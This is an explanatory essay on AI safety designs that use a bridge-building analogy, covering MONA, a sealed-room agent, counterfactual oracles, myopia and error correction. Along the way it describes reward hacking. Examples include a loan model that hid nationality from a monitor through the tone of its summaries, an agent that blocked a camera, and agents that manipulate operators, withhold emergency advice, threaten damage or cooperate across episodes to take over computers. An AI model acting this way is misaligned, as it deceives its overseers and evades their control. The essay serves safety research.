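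Path-specific objectives don't solve the problem either. Suppose the bridge builder writes a second program to test designs, and the simplest version pursues a sturdy bridge by any available means. This program might take over the power supply. The bridge builder would get no credit for that but would also lose nothing, so it has no reason to write the program differently.

### Training with some of the incentives removed

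Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained language models with a related method at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it, however much later they come. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", gives it credit only for

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing how things turn out. A causal diagram of the method then has no path through later states or rewards, so the agent has no incentive to control them.

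In one experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances more sceptically for some nationalities and to base its decision on the tone. The monitor looked only for mentions of nationality and did not detect this. Under MONA, the model's score was close to the best achievable without using nationality.

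A simple grid world comes closer to the bridge builder's situation. An agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view with one block, then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one, as intended.

MONA doesn't distinguish the valley from the outside. The bridge builder would get credit for taking a second computer to speed up next week's design work only if the overseer approved at the time. The AI could still order a backup generator if the overseer liked the idea. MONA wouldn't discourage a single action that wrote a finished bridge into memory and earned an immediate reward. The AI would also have an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

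MONA's results depend on keeping outcomes out of the approval. When the researchers had a frozen copy of a model complete each loan decision and based approval on the result, the trained model again conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. The researchers also consider judging actions by their outcomes in a simulator. As with the toy world, the AI would then have no incentive to exploit anything the simulator leaves out, but this approach would lose most of MONA's other benefits.

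Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. That view is less reassuring than it was in January 2025, because OpenAI has since discovered that training had rewarded an agent for copying a hidden software library.

### What each design requires and gives up

| Design | What people have to get right | What they give up |
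|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | Which variables to mark, and how these would behave by default | Benefits from changing the marked variables, and the AI's own reason not to damage them |
| Counterfactual planning | What to change in the model, and the accuracy of everything else | Plans that allow for the changes the model leaves out |
| Toy-world design | The physics, the requirements, and whether a design contains an agent | Work that depends on real people and events |
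| MONA | The overseer's judgement of each step, and steps short enough to judge | Good plans whose value the overseer can't see in advance |

The last kind of loss can be large. The Go program AlphaGo once made a move that top players first took for a blunder and later thought brilliant. The MONA paper says its method probably could not have produced that move.

If the toy world lacks frost, the engineers will find out when a real bridge cracks. But they may not notice an agent they overlooked in the design, because the bridge may work perfectly for as long as that suits the agent. Similarly, a computer that nobody marked causes no visible trouble until the AI takes it over.

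For a firm that only wants a bridge in the simulated valley, counterfactual planning looks like the easiest of these designs to use. The firm wrote the valley's rules, so it can give the AI those rules to plan with instead of having to find and edit the server in a learned model. The AI won't prepare for power cuts or floods, but the staff can buy a generator and warn the firm before they flood anything. A firm that wants to build real bridges also has to solve the problem of agents in designs, which none of the four methods solves yet.

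## Designs that cut the link between the outside and the agent's success

A counterfactual planner leaves the server room alone because its program gives it a false model in which nothing it does there matters. Developers could also try to make such a model true, by ensuring that no change to the outside can improve the AI's score. The AI would then have no reason to act there, even if it learned to model the world perfectly.

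### A sealed room with an operator inside

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. If anyone presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step earns 0. The agent chooses its actions only to maximize its total reward in the current episode.

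The agent can affect the outside only through the operator, who can't act there until the door opens. By then it is too late to change the episode's rewards, so the agent would gain nothing by having the operator buy it a faster computer. If it is earning a reward of 0.7 per step and has 20 steps left, persuading the operator to leave would lose it 14 in reward.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, propose a glass room inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. They think a nation or a large company could afford it.

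The firm could put the simulated valley in such a room and have the operator score the bridge before leaving. The AI would then have no use for computers elsewhere. If the power came through a cable, a power cut could still ruin the bridge, but the AI couldn't affect the power station before it received its score.

### Why the walls are not enough

The agent has to learn where its rewards come from, and it acts on what it believes. Its reward could be the number the operator enters, or it could be the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could change later. Both hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well, and they make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory. But an agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting a chain of events, after leaving the room, that ended with someone rewriting the stored reward. A causal diagram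 of this agent's beliefs would therefore include a useful path through the outside, even though a diagram of the real room has none.

Since ordinary experience can't separate the hypotheses, Cohen and colleagues rely on the weight the agent gives each one at the start. Every hypothesis is a program that works in two phases. During an episode, it has only *ℓ* cells of memory with which to predict the rewards. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory to work out what has happened outside. Its initial weight is proportional to

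β^*ℓ*,

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose, and the weight also depends on the program itself. A program that treats the outside as frozen during the episode can put off simulating it. To predict a reward that depends on later tampering, a program has to work out during the episode what the operator will do after leaving, which should take more cells.

Suppose the first hypothesis needs 1,000 cells and the tampering hypothesis needs 1,050. With β = 1/2 and everything else equal, the first starts with an advantage of 2⁵⁰ to 1, or about 10¹⁵ to 1. This advantage stays the same as long as nobody tampers, whereas in the leaky valley each leak reduced the advantage of the hypothesis that only the valley exists.

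Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause. They prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will plan only with benign models from some episode onwards. The proof has three steps:

1. The agent plans with its most probable model, which eventually predicts the results of the agent's actual behaviour as accurately as one likes.
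2. If β is small enough, this model will probably end up using no more memory during episodes than a perfectly accurate model, because every additional cell multiplies a model's weight by β.
3. Any non-benign model that is this accurate uses more memory than that, so the agent's model must be benign.

The third step depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption. If that assumption is false, a harsher penalty on memory can make things worse. Suppose a shortcut reduces the memory that the tampering hypothesis needs to 990 cells. That hypothesis then starts with an advantage of about a thousand to one if β is 1/2, and ten billion to one if β is 1/10. The agent could use it to plan and try to trick the operator.

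A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen's online post about an earlier version of the design, argued that the agent could act on such a mistake only finitely many times, because each attempt would test the hypothesis. This argument works if the attempts fail, but a successful one would leave an altered record that seemed to confirm the hypothesis. Even one attempt could do serious harm. Cohen replied that he had wanted a proof that didn't rely on the agent behaving dangerously along the way.

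Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence for the assumption in OpenAI's Gym, a collection of simple control problems with a public leaderboard. For each of ten problems, they found the smallest neural network among the agents that performed above the median. The network for a problem with 2 state variables had 20 units in its widest layer, and one for a problem with 24 had 400. But the network for a harder problem with the same 24 variables had 1,600, so size doesn't depend only on the number of variables. The assumption is also about how a model of the room compares with a model of the room and the outside together, whereas the Gym problems are separate from one another. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

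The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes pass before the agent settles on benign models. Cohen and colleagues expect, based on an informal argument, that it will learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans there. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some early episodes and gradually stops doing so. But nobody could run the agent as they define it, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives. Current language models aren't trained with the memory penalty, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about what such a model would do in the same room.

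The agent could still use the operator to get higher reward. One commenter on Cohen's post expected the agent to manipulate the operator's mind if it could. The commenter also imagined asking it whether certain symptoms require emergency treatment. If they do, the agent does better to answer no, because the operator would leave after hearing yes. The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside unless it received a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving.

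### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The agent in the sealed room has a reason to influence the operator because the operator reads its text and then sets its reward. In a counterfactual oracle, nobody who reads an answer has any effect on its score. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe the procedure:

1. Someone asks the oracle about a quantity that a machine can later measure, such as a company's profit.
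2. The oracle gives its answer, and a random process decides whether to hide it.
3. If the answer stays visible, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and people then read the answer.
4. If the process hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

Let *I* be 1 if the process hides the answer and 0 otherwise, let *F* be the true value and let *o* be the answer. The reward is

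*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle does best on average by giving its honest expectation of *F*. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle therefore reports what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

A counterfactual oracle earns reward only if its answer goes unread. Suppose the chance of that is 1 percent. An honest forecast scores 0.9 on average. A message designed to manipulate readers scores only 0.2 as a forecast, but it would persuade readers who controlled the reward to give the oracle a 1. An ordinary oracle with such readers would send the manipulative message. For the counterfactual oracle, the honest forecast is worth 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 and the manipulative message 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, because the oracle earns nothing in the other 99 percent of cases, even if the manipulation works perfectly.

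These rewards are so small that even a slight flaw in the procedure could matter. If manipulated readers could still get the oracle a reward of 1 with probability *q*, the manipulative message would be worth 0.002 + 0.99*q*, which exceeds 0.009 once *q* is above about 0.7 percent. If only one answer in a thousand went unread, the threshold would fall to about 0.07 percent. Hiding fewer answers makes the oracle more useful, but the shutdown and the reward system then have to be more reliable.

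Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If anyone read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, a forecast of 6 led to a profit of 7.8, while a forecast of 10.5 would have led to a profit of exactly 10.5. The network learned only from forecasts that nobody read. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on the forecasts people read did not, because it was still predicting what profits would have been if nobody had read them.

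The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce forecasts of what happens when no one reads them, but the network had no way to plan to manipulate people, so the experiment doesn't show that a trained system would resist doing so. Training also takes many questions. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being hidden, it takes about 50,000 questions to get 500 scored answers.

People can also undermine the design by asking a second oracle the same question after the first answer disappears. The first oracle might expect this, and its forecast would then include the effect of people reading the second answer. In Holtman's variant, people can read every answer, but the question-answering system plans as if they always saw a blank screen.

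If the firm scored only the bridge designs that nobody looked at, the AI would gain nothing by influencing people through its designs. But it would still need electricity during the runs that were scored, and it would have a reason to tamper with the automatic scorer if it could reach it. An oracle avoids these problems only because it can do nothing except answer questions.

### Caring only about the present episode

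An agent is myopic if it gives no weight to anything after the current episode or, in the strictest form, after the current action. The sealed room depends on myopia, because an agent that cared about tomorrow's rewards might persuade the operator to do something tonight that would raise them. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, an oracle that can choose only from a short list of harmless answers, also depends on myopia. If five bits is the longest safe message, an oracle that cared about later questions could combine two five-bit answers into a dangerous ten-bit message.

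Myopia removes an agent's incentive to pursue its goal through the outside only when the benefit of doing so comes later. The MONA experiments by Farquhar and colleagues are evidence that training can keep models from learning multi-step tricks, but models would have had to learn those tricks from later rewards. A model that already had longer-term aims might keep them despite such training.

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an online post, makes a related distinction between myopic training, which rewards each episode separately, and myopic cognition, in which the agent cares only about the current episode. It tests agents with a button that gives the agent 1 point now and takes 10 points from the agent in the next episode. We would expect a myopic agent that wants reward to press it.

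But the agent may expect its counterparts in other episodes to reason as it does. If it presses the button, the previous agent probably did too, so it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, the previous agent probably refrained, so it gets 0. It may therefore refrain even though it cares only about its own episode. An agent that judges actions only by what they cause would still press the button, because the previous agent has already chosen.

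Cooperation of this kind could again give the bridge builder a reason to take over other computers. Suppose the AI in each episode can spend effort worth 1 on taking over computers that will be worth 3 to the AI in the next episode. If every AI does this, each one after the first has a net gain of 2.

An agent's uncertainty about which step it is at can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button gives the agent 1 point but takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know its step should refrain from pressing if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is past step 1,000.

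An agent may also wonder whether it is in a simulation. The post describes an agent with two buttons. The first gives it 1 point and ends everything, while the second takes 1 point from it and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. The present agent might be a simulation that the earlier agent is running to decide whether to let it exist. If so, pressing the second button makes its existence more likely. In the sealed room, an agent that believed someone outside was simulating it might try to please that person, since its rewards within the episode would then depend on the outside after all.

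The post suggests that the sealed-room agent might avoid this problem because it plans with only its most probable model. A commenter replied that this doesn't help if the agent thinks it is probably in a simulation. The post also proposes agents that never cooperate with their copies or reason about which copy they are. An agent that judges actions only by what they cause meets most of these requirements, but it might rewrite itself into a more cooperative agent if it expected to gain.

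Another commenter expects that, given suitable training tasks, current reinforcement learning will discourage cooperation between episodes because it usually rewards individual actions. Selecting among whole agents might encourage such cooperation. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident risked their own results for others, but they don't show whether this prediction is correct because they may have learned to cooperate in training.

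### Goals about the world and goals about an output

Myopia limits when an agent's goal applies, but leaves open what the goal is about. In an online discussion, one participant distinguished goals about the state of the world, the agent's own experience, and the agent's own output. The bridge builder might want the bridge to stand, want to see a standing bridge, or want the plan it submits to satisfy a formula for sturdiness. If it wants to see a standing bridge, it could gather computers and run copies of itself that see one. The participant preferred goals about output, in an agent that doesn't consider the effects of its output.

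"Output" here has to mean the result that the agent's code defines mathematically. A goal about the memory cells that hold the result is a goal about the world, and it would give the agent a reason to protect those cells. Another participant pointed out that a goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs by scoring each output according to its expected consequences. The score therefore must not depend on consequences. For example, it could use a formula for the loads on each pier, but not an estimate of how long the firm will keep the bridge.

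This would remove the agent's reason to influence what happens after it submits a plan, but the agent would still have a reason to want more computing power to find a good plan. Developers have no reliable way to train a system to have such a goal, as is also true of a goal about the abstract valley.

### Keeping hardware faults out of the domain

Even if the AI's goal is about the abstract valley, the firm needs a server that computes that valley correctly. Faults could let the outside change what the server computes, and the AI could learn to cause these faults. The person who proposed the toy-world design suggested that enough error detection and correction could make the hardware as reliable as anyone wanted.

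One simple method is to do every calculation on several machines and accept the majority result. Suppose, for illustration, that each machine gets one operation in a million wrong, that the faults are independent, and that machines that fail on the same operation give the same wrong result. With three machines, the majority is wrong about three times in 10¹² operations, and with five, about once in 10¹⁷. In a run of 10¹⁵ operations, which takes about 12 days at a billion a second, one machine would make about a billion errors, three would make about 3,000, and five would have about a 1 percent chance of making any.

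The calculation depends on the faults being independent. If quarrying in a certain rhythm flips neighbouring bits in one machine's memory, it may flip the same bits in every machine of the same design, and the majority vote would then give the wrong value. Using different kinds of chips or storing the data in different patterns would help, but only against faults the designers thought of.

A commenter on the toy-world proposal expected a toy world to leak in ways that nobody had noticed. Quantum cryptography is perfectly secure in theory, but early devices leaked because they sometimes sent several particles where the theory assumed one, and an eavesdropper could intercept the extras. Even if engineers need to prevent only leaks into the valley, they can't test for a kind of leak that nobody has imagined. The sealed room has the same weakness, since its walls block only the known ways for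 information to travel.

Error correction also can't stop the staff from switching off every machine or deliberately changing the valley on all of them, so an AI that cared about the physical run would still have reason to influence the staff. No experiment has shown whether a capable AI in a simulation with strong error correction would stop looking for faults.
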